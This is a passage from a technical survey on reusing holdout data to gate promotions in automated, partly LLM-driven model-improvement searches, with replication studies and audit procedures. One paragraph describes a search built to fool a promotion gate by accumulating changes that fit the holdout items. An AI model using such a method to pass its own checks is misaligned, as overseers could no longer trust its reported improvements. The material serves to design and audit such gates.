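The gate becomes stricter as the run goes on, and promotions tighten it far more than rounds do. In round 1, a candidate that differs from the incumbent on 500 items has to win 287 of them. In round 1,000, after ten promotions, it has to win about 400. This is a problem for most searches, because improvements usually get smaller over time. An operator who expects later improvements of about one point should size the holdout set for the last row of the table.

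The formula gives an approximate threshold, and a candidate exactly at the threshold can still fail by chance. With *d* at 5 percent and 10,000 items, the standard error of the lead is about 0.22 points, so a candidate must be about 0.3 points above the threshold to pass 90 percent of the time.

Sun and colleagues show that part of this strictness is unavoidable. They consider gates that promote a candidate when its standardised lead exceeds a threshold, and construct a search that defeats any such gate whose threshold grows too slowly. Each candidate combines a tiny real improvement with a random change that has no effect on true performance. A promotion means that the random change happened to suit the holdout items. After collecting enough of these changes, the search submits a candidate that strengthens all of them without improving true performance, and the gate promotes it. To prevent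 this, the required evidence must grow at about the same rate as REUSE's count of histories. The proof assumes a search designed to deceive the gate. It also uses graded scores, so it does not rule out a more lenient rule for pass-or-fail items.

An operator can make the gate less strict by submitting fewer candidates to it. Sun and colleagues point out that the search can choose its best candidate on development data and submit only that one, which makes *K* equal to 1. Rounds without a submission then need not count. If the search submits 50 candidates, one at a time, and ten are promoted, *L* ends at about 39 instead of 102, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 39,000 items instead of 102,000.

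### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset of forest plots described by 54 features such as elevation and soil type. The task was to predict whether a plot had one particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the training pipeline, each altering at most two settings. The candidates trained on 50,000 examples, and the search could see scores on another 20,000. The gate reused either 2,000 or 10,000 further examples. The researchers estimated true performance on a separate 50,000 examples that no method used, and they ran every gate 30 times at each holdout size.

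Five rival gates promoted whichever candidate had the largest positive gain on the gate's data, however small. They differed in which earlier configuration the language model edited next. The best-of-K gate always continued from the incumbent. So did a gate modelled on the SICA coding agent, but it also showed the language model a list of past high scorers. The others chose from an archive of earlier configurations, as the self-improving agent DGM and the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve do. Two more rivals used statistical tests that approximate the sign test. One, modelled on the PACE method, tested every candidate at the 5 percent level. The other divided 5 percent equally among all 1,600 possible candidates. All seven rivals let the search see scores on the gate's data.

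The table gives the final improvement over the starting model in percentage points, and the share of promotions that brought no improvement on the 50,000 examples.

| Gate | Final improvement, 2,000 items | False promotions, 2,000 items | Final improvement, 10,000 items | False promotions, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 7.04 | 75 of 390 (19%) | 7.19 | 71 of 426 (17%) |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 72 of 370 (19%) | 6.56 | 62 of 376 (16%) |
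| DGM-style | 3.89 | 34 of 193 (18%) | 4.03 | 18 of 217 (8%) |
| Elite (AlphaEvolve-style) | 6.72 | 89 of 429 (21%) | 6.85 | 59 of 410 (14%) |
| Niche-elite (AlphaEvolve-style) | 6.46 | 71 of 370 (19%) | 6.37 | 44 of 373 (12%) |
| PACE-style, 5% per test | 6.45 | 4 of 193 (2%) | 7.23 | 3 of 243 (1%) |
| Equal division of 5% | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

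REUSE made no false promotions and did as well as the best competing methods. Equal division blocked most of the progress with 2,000 items but came within 0.3 points of REUSE with 10,000 items.

The best-of-K gate made false promotions in nearly every run, yet it ended with models about as good as REUSE's at both holdout sizes. The worst false promotion lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later real improvements more than made up for such losses. The gate's measured improvement exceeded the true one by only 0.43 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 points with 10,000, so even 1,600 candidates and full access to the scores caused little overfitting. These results give little reason to prefer REUSE for a team that only wants a good model at the end of the search.

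The false promotions matter more if each promoted model goes straight into service, because users then get every bad one. They also matter if someone relies on the log as a record of progress. With 2,000 items, the best-of-K gate recorded about 13 promotions per run and REUSE recorded about three. Every one of REUSE's promotions was worth at least 1.2 points.

The search space may also have masked differences between the gates. Many runs ended with exactly the same improvement, such as 7.24 or 7.37 points, which suggests that they reached the same few configurations. No rival run improved by more than 7.44 points, while six REUSE runs gained between 9 and 11. A larger space, where a bad promotion could send the search in the wrong direction for a long time, might show clearer differences between the gates.

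It is also hard to tell how much of REUSE's success is due to its error budget, because the development set did much of the filtering. The search revised a draft using the 20,000 development examples and submitted it only if it was clearly better on them. As a result, in a follow-up with 2,000 items, REUSE tested the gate's data only about four times per run. A variant that tested the best development candidate in every round still made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 items and 100 with 10,000, compared with 97 and 177 for the main version. Sun and colleagues weakened the development filtering in ten further runs by using only 500 development examples and a looser screen. The gate rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the incumbent. When they removed the gate's test, there were six false promotions, although final performance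 was not significantly different.

Some promotions counted as false may have been slightly beneficial, and some counted as beneficial may not have been. If two models differ on 5 percent of items, the standard error of their difference on 50,000 examples is about 0.1 percentage points, so the experiment could not reliably classify promotions worth less than that. REUSE's record of no false promotions in 60 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a method with a 5 percent chance of a false promotion per run would still produce that record about 5 percent of the time.

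REUSE also reports lower bounds on total improvement. Adding up the lower bounds for each promotion gave an average of 0.92 points with 2,000 items and 2.67 with 10,000, while the true improvements were about 7 points. Comparing the final model with the starting model gave higher bounds, 3.10 and 5.33 points, because it needs one safety margin instead of one per promotion. Both kinds of bound were below the true improvement in all 60 runs.

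The paper is a preprint from September 2026 and covers one dataset, one small language model and a limited choice of settings. The language model was not trying to exploit the gate, and a stronger one might find ways to fit the data that this one missed. The mathematical guarantee does not depend on how strong the search is, but the comparison of final performance does.

### Allowing a small share of false promotions

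Guaranteeing no false promotions becomes difficult in a long run, so a gate can instead limit the expected share of promotions that are false. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate of this kind, called TRUST. It counts a promotion as false only if it lowers performance by at least a set tolerance, so harmless changes can pass. TRUST lowers its bar after each promotion, because one more mistake is a smaller share of a larger total. REUSE raises its bar after each promotion.

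On question-answering and programming tasks, 46 percent of the updates accepted by a gate that took any higher score were inferior. TRUST reduced this to 3 percent and reached higher final scores than the other gates based on statistical tests. Bad updates also did more damage than in the Covertype experiment. Under the simple gate, the largest fall from an earlier performance peak averaged about 5 points, compared with 0.05 under TRUST.

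TRUST's weakness is how it handles reused data. It requires more evidence from items it has used before, by an amount the operator chooses. Its guarantee holds only if that amount is at least as large as the actual bias from reuse, which Gao and colleagues assume in their proof. REUSE does not need this assumption because it limits the information the search receives and counts the possible histories.

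A limit on the share of false promotions holds on average over many decisions. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a gate for model updates evaluated on clinical data, and states that its bound of this type covers the acceptance procedure over a population of tasks, not any one deployed model. Such a limit therefore suits an operator who runs many gates or can easily reverse a bad promotion. If a single bad model in service could cause serious harm, the operator needs a limit on the chance of any false promotion, and enough data to meet it.

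## Checking a reused holdout set against fresh data

The guarantees in the previous sections describe what the most harmful possible search could do. An operator whose gate has already tested thousands of candidates wants to know what the actual search did. The direct way to find out is an audit with fresh data, meaning newly collected items that have had no influence on any candidate:

1. Collect new items by the original recipe, using the same sources, labelling instructions and filters.
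2. Remove any new item that duplicates an old one.
3. Score many old models on the new items, including weak and early ones as well as the current model.
4. Plot each model as a point, with its old score on the horizontal axis and its new score on the vertical axis.

### How to read the plot

When each model's score on the new items is plotted against its score on the reused holdout set, models with equal scores lie on the diagonal and models that did worse on the new items lie below it. One model's drop is not enough to distinguish adaptive overfitting from a change in the population, but the two causes affect a group of models differently.

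Adaptive overfitting should cause the largest drops for the models that developers tuned longest against the old items, which are usually the newest and highest-scoring ones. On the plot, the points would continue to the right but level off, and the order of the models would partly scramble. If the new items are just harder, every model drops and the order stays much the same. Suppose three successive models scored 88, 90 and 92 percent on the old set. On harder items, they might score 84, 86.5 and 89. If the later gains came from adaptive overfitting, they might instead score 88, 89 and 88.5 on the new set.

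### A new test set for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Researchers had competed on it for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of about 2,000 pictures for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). CIFAR-10 was a good candidate for adaptive overfitting because, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes, researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set.

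CIFAR-10's pictures came from a larger collection that files images under keywords. Recht and colleagues found the keyword for every CIFAR-10 picture and gave their new test set the same mix of keywords. The mix mattered because the most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber". One researcher looked at the existing pictures for each keyword and chose similar new ones, following the original labelling instructions. A second researcher removed unclear pictures. The team also removed near-duplicates of old pictures and ran no model on the new set until it was final.

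All 30 models did worse on the new images. A standard ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.5 to 85.2 percent, and the best model's fell from 97.1 to 93.0. The best model kept its rank, and most of the others moved by three places or fewer. Retuning the models' settings recovered only about 0.6 points. In a linear fit, each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.6 points on the new one. When Recht and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 with newer models, the slope was 1.69 and the best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent.

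Adaptive overfitting predicts a slope below 1, so a slope above 1 is evidence against it, but weaker evidence than it seems. No model can score above 100 percent, so good models' scores are closer together on easy items and further apart on harder ones. A harder test set therefore produces a slope above 1 even if later models have no special advantage on it.

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. Accuracies on the reused and fresh sets then follow a straight line on the probit scale, which converts each percentage to the matching position on a normal curve (50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2). If the only change is that all the pictures are harder by the same amount, every model's accuracy falls by the same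 distance on this scale.

The CIFAR-10 results come close to that pattern:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| Best model in 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

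The new test set being uniformly harder explains nearly all of the slope. This explanation also allows for little extra overfitting in the best model. If half a point of that model's 98.4 percent accuracy on the old test set had come from overfitting to it, the same probit drop would have put the model at about 94.3 percent on the new one. It scored 95.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 94.5 to 96.4.

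### ImageNet-v2 and three ways of choosing images

The 2019 paper applied the same method to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. ImageNet's creators had searched for candidate photographs online and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to pick the ones that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues took new photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and showed each to at least ten workers. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Photographs with a low frequency tend to be confusing or badly labelled.

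They mixed original ImageNet photographs into the tasks and found that workers picked these 71 percent of the time on average. They then built three test sets of 10,000 photographs, all from the same pool of candidates:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original selection frequencies in each class | 73% | −11.8 points |
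| At random from those that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs alone moved the average accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the spread among all the convolutional networks tested, apart from AlexNet, the earliest, and a few built to match it. An operator who collects the same kind of data a second time could easily shift every score by more than the gains the gate is meant to detect.

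The set with matched frequencies became known as ImageNet-v2. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5 percent on the original set to 44.0 percent on this one, and the accuracy of the best model on the original set fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The order of the models hardly changed, and the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.11.

A drop of 11 to 14 points is far too large to be sampling error on 10,000 photographs. Recht and colleagues considered two other explanations, the adaptivity gap, which comes from reuse, and a change of population. Neither can be measured directly. They thought the adaptivity gap was unlikely to be the main cause because later models gained at least as much on the new set as on the old one, which left the change of population as the leading explanation.

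They also note that this method cannot detect one form of overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the order and the slope would look just as they do. Ruling this out would require new items from exactly the original population.

On the probit scale, AlexNet's accuracy dropped by 0.31 and the best model's by 0.36, slightly more than a uniform shift predicts. With AlexNet's drop, the best model would have scored 73.7 percent instead of 72.2. Some of this difference is probably sampling error, and the new set may also have a wider mix of easy and hard photographs, but 1.5 points of adaptive overfitting would also fit the data. The replication shows that years of progress on ImageNet were real, but it can't settle questions about differences of a single point, which is the scale at which a promotion gate operates.

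### Noise in choosing the new items

Most of the ImageNet drop came from the way the researchers matched selection frequencies. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that selection frequencies from ten workers only roughly measure how clear a photograph is. The pool from Flickr contained many mediocre photographs, and some got high selection frequencies by luck. When the researchers matched such a photograph to an ImageNet photograph with the same measured frequency, the ImageNet one was usually clearer.

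Here luck affects which test items are selected, just as it affects which models are selected. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads each time. They will look the same as the trick coins, but another ten flips would show the difference. In their simplified model of the matching process, the new test set mixes the intended photographs with unfiltered ones. For one illustrative choice of settings, ten workers per photograph would leave about 29 percent of the mixture unfiltered.

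Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph from ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 to 40 workers, mixing the two sets in the same tasks. Workers picked the original photographs 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent of the time, whereas the first measurement had put the new ones two points ahead. The researchers then calculated what accuracy on ImageNet-v2 would be if its photographs had the same mix of selection frequencies as the originals. This correction reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A further correction, for the noise that remains even with 40 workers, reduced it to 4.6 points by one method and to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, by another.

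The original data supported the same explanation. Repeating the matching with only five of the ten workers' answers per photograph increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

This correction helps explain the drop, but it also weakens the case against adaptive overfitting. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer have a clear extra advantage on the new set. At the lower end of that range, 0.92, about 2 of the 26 points that separate AlexNet from the best model would not carry over to new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues could not divide the remaining 3.6 points between adaptive overfitting and a change of population. They suspect that more of it comes from the measurement process, for example because some workers accept almost anything and workers' standards may have changed between the two rounds of labelling.

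An operator can avoid this problem by not using a noisy quality score to choose new items that match old ones. If some filtering is unavoidable, the same people should rate a sample of old and new items together after the selection. Ratings used to choose items overstate their quality, so they can't show whether the new items match the old ones.

### Old and new items from the same pool

The matching problem disappears if somebody collects one large set, splits it at random and keeps part hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden part for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the early 1990s, nearly has one. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the original processing steps and rebuilt the missing 50,000 from the archive of scanned handwriting.

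Error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits for almost every model:

| Model | Error on the 10,000 released digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, an early neural network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best public model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The ranking was almost the same on both sets, and the best model stayed the best. Yadav and Bottou conclude that overfitting from reusing the test set is real but far less severe than feared. Even that may overstate the effect, because all the models were tested on the same 10,000 released digits. If those happened to be slightly easy, every model would score better on them, including simple methods that need little tuning. The released digits were not a purely random sample, since nearly half came from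 48 census employees whose digits are unusually clean.

Kaggle competitions provide many more cases. Kaggle splits each competition's test data into a public part, whose scores contestants see as they work, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Because the split is normally random, a gap between the two scores does not reflect a change of population.

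They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores were close across the full set of submissions. The largest of these competitions received 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 items in each of its public and private test sets. They then examined the top 10 percent of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, the top entries' public accuracy was about one point higher than their private accuracy in one competition and lower by a similar amount in another.

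A third test checked whether each gap was larger than a random split would produce. Usually, more submissions had large gaps than chance would predict. This excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but the test treats similar submissions as independent and, on very large test sets, flags differences too small to matter. Roelofs and colleagues found more signs of overfitting as their tests became more sensitive, but the effects were still small, typically under one point of accuracy.

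Five accuracy competitions had clearly larger gaps, and all of them had faults in their data:

- One, on detecting surfaces for robots, had a split that was not random, as its organisers confirmed.
- One had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.
- One had a public set of 90 items.
- Two had private sets of 209 and 100 items.

Most of the large gaps were in competitions run for university classes, which may get less quality control. Based on the accuracy results, Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. Those items need to be independent, as the case of the seven brains shows, so a gate with 10,000 transactions from 40 customers may have a much smaller effective holdout set than its operator thinks.

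The 86 competitions with other scoring rules looked similar, but the available data were not enough to test whether the results were due to chance. Most of the measured gaps are also averages over all submissions, so a few badly overfitted entries could go unnoticed. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) instead uses the competitions with the largest gaps to illustrate the danger of tuning to the public score. But a large gap alone can't show that tuning was the cause, since the worst cases in the meta-analysis had faulty splits or tiny test sets.

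At least one Kaggle team overfit in a way that matters for automated gates. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated collisions, it led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private results.

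### Rank changes and shared luck

Changes in ranking on fresh data are weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear, because models with nearly equal scores can change places by chance. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rank changes for this reason. *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper on a benchmark for search engines, describes a public leaderboard that used 5,793 queries and a private check that used only 45. The run that led the public leaderboard came third or fourth on average in the private check, depending on the measure. Its possible ranks were also much more spread out there, as expected with so few queries.

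Chance can also shift the scores of a whole group of models together. In the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, the top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, probably because the public set contained a few more hard photographs. An unusually easy or hard sample moves every model's score in the same direction, so 50 models that all dropped by half a point are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

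### Language benchmarks

The first replications for language gave results like those for images. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, and found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. How far the models' scores fell depended strongly on where the new passages came from, and people's scores were much steadier.

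With large language models, a gap can also come from test questions leaking into the training text. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems written to mirror the popular GSM8k benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems. The drops affected almost every size and version in certain model families, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8k problems tended to have larger gaps. This points to leakage, because a gap caused by adaptive overfitting would have depended on how much a model was tuned against the benchmark, not on how likely it was to generate the benchmark's text.

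*MathArena* (2025) used contests that publish new problems every year. On the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, many models scored 10 to 20 percent better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would suggest, which the paper attributes to contamination. Each year's contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points. A search also found eight of the 2025 problems online in a similar form, so that set was not entirely fresh.

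More recent evidence suggests that test data leakage has spread. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base language models, which have had no further training for particular uses, on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those items substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking of the models. If candidates at a gate build on a public language model, a plot of old against new scores may show a gap that the gate's feedback did not cause. To check, the operator can group the points by base model. Leakage should produce a gap for every candidate built on a contaminated base model, including the first, whereas the gap from adaptive overfitting should grow during the search.

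All of these replications, except perhaps the Higgs team's entry, cover research done at a human pace. Many people tried ideas over months or years, and most of them saw only some of the scores. None of the replications tests a program that submits thousands of candidates, each built on the results of the last. They are good evidence that reuse by people does limited damage to a large test set, but they don't show that a particular automated gate is safe, so its operator has to audit it.

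### Auditing the gate with 10,000 items

Suppose the gate in the running example has tested about 36,000 candidates and promoted 50. As before, the bar is 91 percent, 1 candidate in 1,000 has a true performance of 91.5 percent, and the rest have a true performance of 90 percent. The operator has kept a copy of every model. For the audit, the operator collects 5,000 fresh items and scores the 50 promoted models on them, along with 50 rejected models for comparison.

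It is best to draw the 50 rejected models at random from candidates that the team built before it received any results. Late in an adaptive search, most rejected candidates are variations on a promoted model, so they inherit whatever that model learned about the holdout set. Near misses are also a poor choice because many of them came close to the threshold by luck. The operator should also rescore all 100 models on the old holdout set to check that the scoring program still reproduces the logged scores.

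On the old set, the promoted models average about 91.4 percent and the rejected ones 90.0. The fresh scores depend on what went wrong:

| What happened | Promoted models on fresh items | Rejected models on fresh items | Lead of the promoted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by luck only | 91.0% | 90.0% | 1.0 points |
| Selection by luck, and harder fresh items | 89.2% | 88.0% | 1.2 points |
| All the gains came from adaptive overfitting | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
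| Adaptive overfitting, and harder fresh items | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 |

In the first row, the promoted models lose about 0.35 points without any overfitting. About 15 of the 50 are lucky passes, which fall from 91.1 to 90, and the other 35 keep nearly all of their score. An operator who expects no drop would therefore wrongly reject a gate that is working as designed. In the second row, the items are harder for every model, and the lead widens slightly because harder items separate good models more. The gate's decisions are still sound, but its scores no longer describe performance on the current population.

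The promoted models' lead over the rejected models distinguishes sound gates from overfitted ones, and it is also the most precise figure in the audit. A single model's score on 5,000 items has a standard error of 0.42 points, and averaging 50 models hardly reduces it because they all answer the same items. A drop of 0.8 points in both groups could therefore be chance. When the two groups are compared, the shared difficulty of the items cancels out, as in a paired comparison. If a promoted and a rejected model get different results on 5 percent of items on average, the standard error of the lead is at most √(0.05/5,000), or 0.32 points.

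Before scoring anything, the operator should write down what result would lead them to reject the gate. A reasonable rule here is to reject it if the lead on the fresh items is less than 0.5 points. This rule would wrongly reject a gate affected only by lucky selection about 5 percent of the time, and it would miss a gate whose gains all came from adaptive overfitting about 6 percent of the time. These figures are approximate because the expected lead of one point depends on assumptions about how many candidates are good. With real data, the operator would estimate the expected lead from the spread of scores in the log.

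Smaller amounts of overfitting will often go undetected. If adaptive overfitting had cost the promoted models half a point on top of their luck, the true lead would be 0.5 points, and the audit would condemn the gate only about half the time. To be caught nine times in ten, overfitting would have to cost nearly a full point, which is almost the entire real improvement. More data or more similar models would help:

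| Fresh items | Disagreement rate | Overfitting that the audit detects nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 2% | 0.6 points |
| 20,000 | 5% | 0.5 points |

With the last two designs, the operator should also raise the 0.5-point limit, because their smaller standard error allows a stricter test with the same 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

A second check compares the first 25 promoted models with the last 25. Overfitting accumulates as the search goes on, so the later models should lose more on the fresh data. This comparison can also have a standard error of up to about 0.3 points, so it will reveal only a large trend. A sudden loss that begins with one model and affects all its descendants suggests that holdout data leaked into that model's training data, rather than overfitting from the search.

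The audit can also identify individual lucky passes fairly well in this example, since a truly better model should beat the comparison group by about 1.5 points and a lucky one should show no advantage. But an operator who then deploys whichever of the 50 has the best fresh score is again selecting for luck, this time on 5,000 items instead of 10,000. Once those scores influence the search for new models, the 5,000 items no longer provide an independent check.

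## Why reused benchmarks held up, and how to tell whether a pipeline shares the reasons

An audit needs fresh data, which an operator can't always get. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that nobody can collect a second test set for some rare or one-time events, such as movements in stock prices. Without fresh data, the operator has to judge the gate from how the search works. Researchers tested thousands of models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle's public data with little harm, although worst-case theory allows errors of many points. The five main explanations for the difference are compatible with each other, and each depends on a property that an automated search may not have.

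### Candidates that make the same mistakes

When one model is a small variation on another, chance raises or lowers their test scores by similar amounts. The union bound ignores this. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how much this similarity helps against overfitting. They define the similarity of two models as the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, or 1 − *d*, where *d* is the disagreement rate.

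Suppose a team fixes *k* candidates in advance, and *N* representative models can stand in for all of them, because every candidate differs from a representative on at most a share *d* of the population. (The exact condition asks for two representatives per candidate, one at least as accurate and one no more accurate.) Unless *d* is very small, every measured score is then, with probability 1 − δ, within

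$$\varepsilon = \max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4N/\delta)}{n}},\ \sqrt{\frac{32\,d\,\ln(4k/\delta)}{n}}\right\}$$

of the true performance. The first term depends only on the number of representatives. The second depends on all *k* candidates, but it shrinks with *d*, because a candidate can be luckier than its representative only on items where the two differ.

The constants make this formula too loose for a typical gate. With 10,000 items, 10,000 candidates and *d* at 5 percent, the second term is 4.7 points, while the ordinary union bound gives 2.5. Mania and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities numerically for ImageNet. They compared 66 well-known models, whose average accuracy was 75.6 percent on 50,000 images. Two such models agreed on 85 percent of images on average, compared with about 62 percent if their errors were independent. By the ordinary union bound, a team could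 test 257,397 models and have a 95 percent chance that every model's score was within one point of its true accuracy. Allowing for similarity raised that number about fourfold. But for a fixed number of models, it narrows the margin by less than 5 percent, because the margin depends on the logarithm of *k*.

All 66 models were right on 27.8 percent of the images and all were wrong on 4.7 percent. Under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and errs independently on the rest, a team could test far more models, about 100 million. Arora and Zhang object that this independence is difficult to verify. Mania and colleagues accept that it isn't exactly true, but they expect the actual number to be even higher because models also tend to agree on the harder images.

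When candidates make similar errors, the best one has a smaller lead from luck. Suppose 10,000 candidates all have a true performance of 90 percent, and any two differ in correctness on the same share *d* of *n* = 10,000 items. The best one leads the average candidate by about 3.85 × √(*d*/(2*n*)). That lead is 1.2 points if their errors are independent (*d* = 18 percent), 0.6 points if *d* is 5 percent, and 0.4 points if *d* is 2 percent. The candidates still share some luck, but an incumbent similar to them shares it too, so it has little effect on promotions.

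These figures all apply to candidates fixed in advance. In an adaptive search, the representatives must also cover every candidate the search might have submitted. Mania and colleagues prove that the error would then grow much more slowly with *k*, but the condition is hard to meet. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 items, a version of their result that matches the benefit of adding noise requires every possible candidate to differ from a representative on at most about two cases in a million. Even then, the guaranteed margin is 34 points.

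A search can also accumulate lucky gains when successive candidates agree on nearly every item. Take again the developer who makes 1,000 small changes to a model of coin flips and keeps each one that raises the score. Each candidate agrees with the one before it on 99.9 percent of items, yet the final model scores 12 points too high and answers about 38 percent of items differently from the starting model. An operator should therefore measure both how much candidates resemble each other and how far promoted models have moved from the starting point.

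Some evidence suggests that automated searches produce similar candidates. Mania and colleagues trained 320 image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and found much more agreement than independent errors would produce. They also examined 20 randomly chosen designs from DARTS, a program that searches adaptively for good network designs. These averaged 96.8 percent accuracy and agreed on 97.5 percent of items, compared with about 94 percent if their errors had been independent. By their calculation, this similarity allowed about ten times as many tests, or 16,000 times as many under the stronger assumption. Language-model agents may also produce near-copies, since they tend to edit one program repeatedly, but there appear to be no published agreement figures for their candidates.

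### Many possible answers

Knowing that an answer is wrong is enough to identify the right one when a task has two labels, but it rules out only one label when there are 1,000. Scores also vary less when there are more labels. On 10,000 items with random labels, the number of correct random guesses typically varies by about 50 with two labels, but by only about three with 1,000.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove a limit on what a searcher with no prior knowledge of the labels can gain. With *m* labels and *k* scores, the inflation is at most about

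$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. While the first term is the larger, the number of tests needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to *m*. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found an efficient attack that matches the limit, so the growth really is proportional. Their attack can choose all its test submissions in advance, and only the final model depends on the scores. A pipeline that scores one large batch and merges the best candidates therefore has all the information that the attack uses.

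The second term becomes the larger one once *k* exceeds *n*/*m*. With 1,000 labels and 10,000 items, that happens after ten candidates. The limit is then lower than for two labels, but it rises in direct proportion to *k*, and by 10,000 candidates it no longer rules out a perfect score. Many labels therefore help most when there are far fewer candidates than items.

Prior knowledge also weakens the protection. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet's 50,000 test images, which have 1,000 possible labels, starting from a model with 75.1 percent accuracy. They made 5,200 queries in each version of the attack:

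| What the attacker took from the model | Gain in measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its probabilities for each label | 0.42 points |
| The same, attacking only the 10,000 images where the model was least confident | 1.44 points |
| The same, choosing only between the model's two most likely labels | 3.0 points |

A majority vote on a coin-flip task of the same size would gain about 10 points, so ImageNet remained harder to overfit even in the last version. Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident. However, an ordinary search that starts from a good model may narrow the labels anyway, because its candidates mostly differ in which of a few plausible answers they choose. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the protection from having many labels survives in an automated search, and a gate for a yes-or-no task, such as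 fraud detection, never had that protection.

### Searches that forget

*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* describes a searcher with a limited memory. The searcher's knowledge is a state that each new result updates, and the next candidate depends only on that state. A "progressive" analyst favours recent results. If two such analysts start with different knowledge and then see the same results, the difference between them shrinks by a factor of at least λ at every step, where λ is below 1. With a suitable method of answering, such as adding noise, the error after *k* steps is about

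$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log k}{n}}, \qquad K = \frac{\ln(1/(1-\lambda))}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

ignoring constants. *K* is roughly the number of recent results that still matter. It is 22 when λ is 0.9, about 460 when λ is 0.99 and about 6,900 when λ is 0.999. If λ is 1, the analyst can remember everything and the worst case returns. The paper also describes a "conservative" analyst, who gives most weight to early results and reacts less and less to new ones.

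The idea that researchers have short memories is supported by an analogy with known human biases and a proof that some standard algorithms behave this way. Arora and Zhang call the idea ultimately untestable and add that it gives no guidance on avoiding overfitting.

A program's memory is easier to test, because an operator can rerun the program. Some automated searches keep an archive of every candidate and its score, so they clearly retain past results. A language-model agent may lose old results when its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, fills up, but it can still retrieve any notes it wrote to a file.

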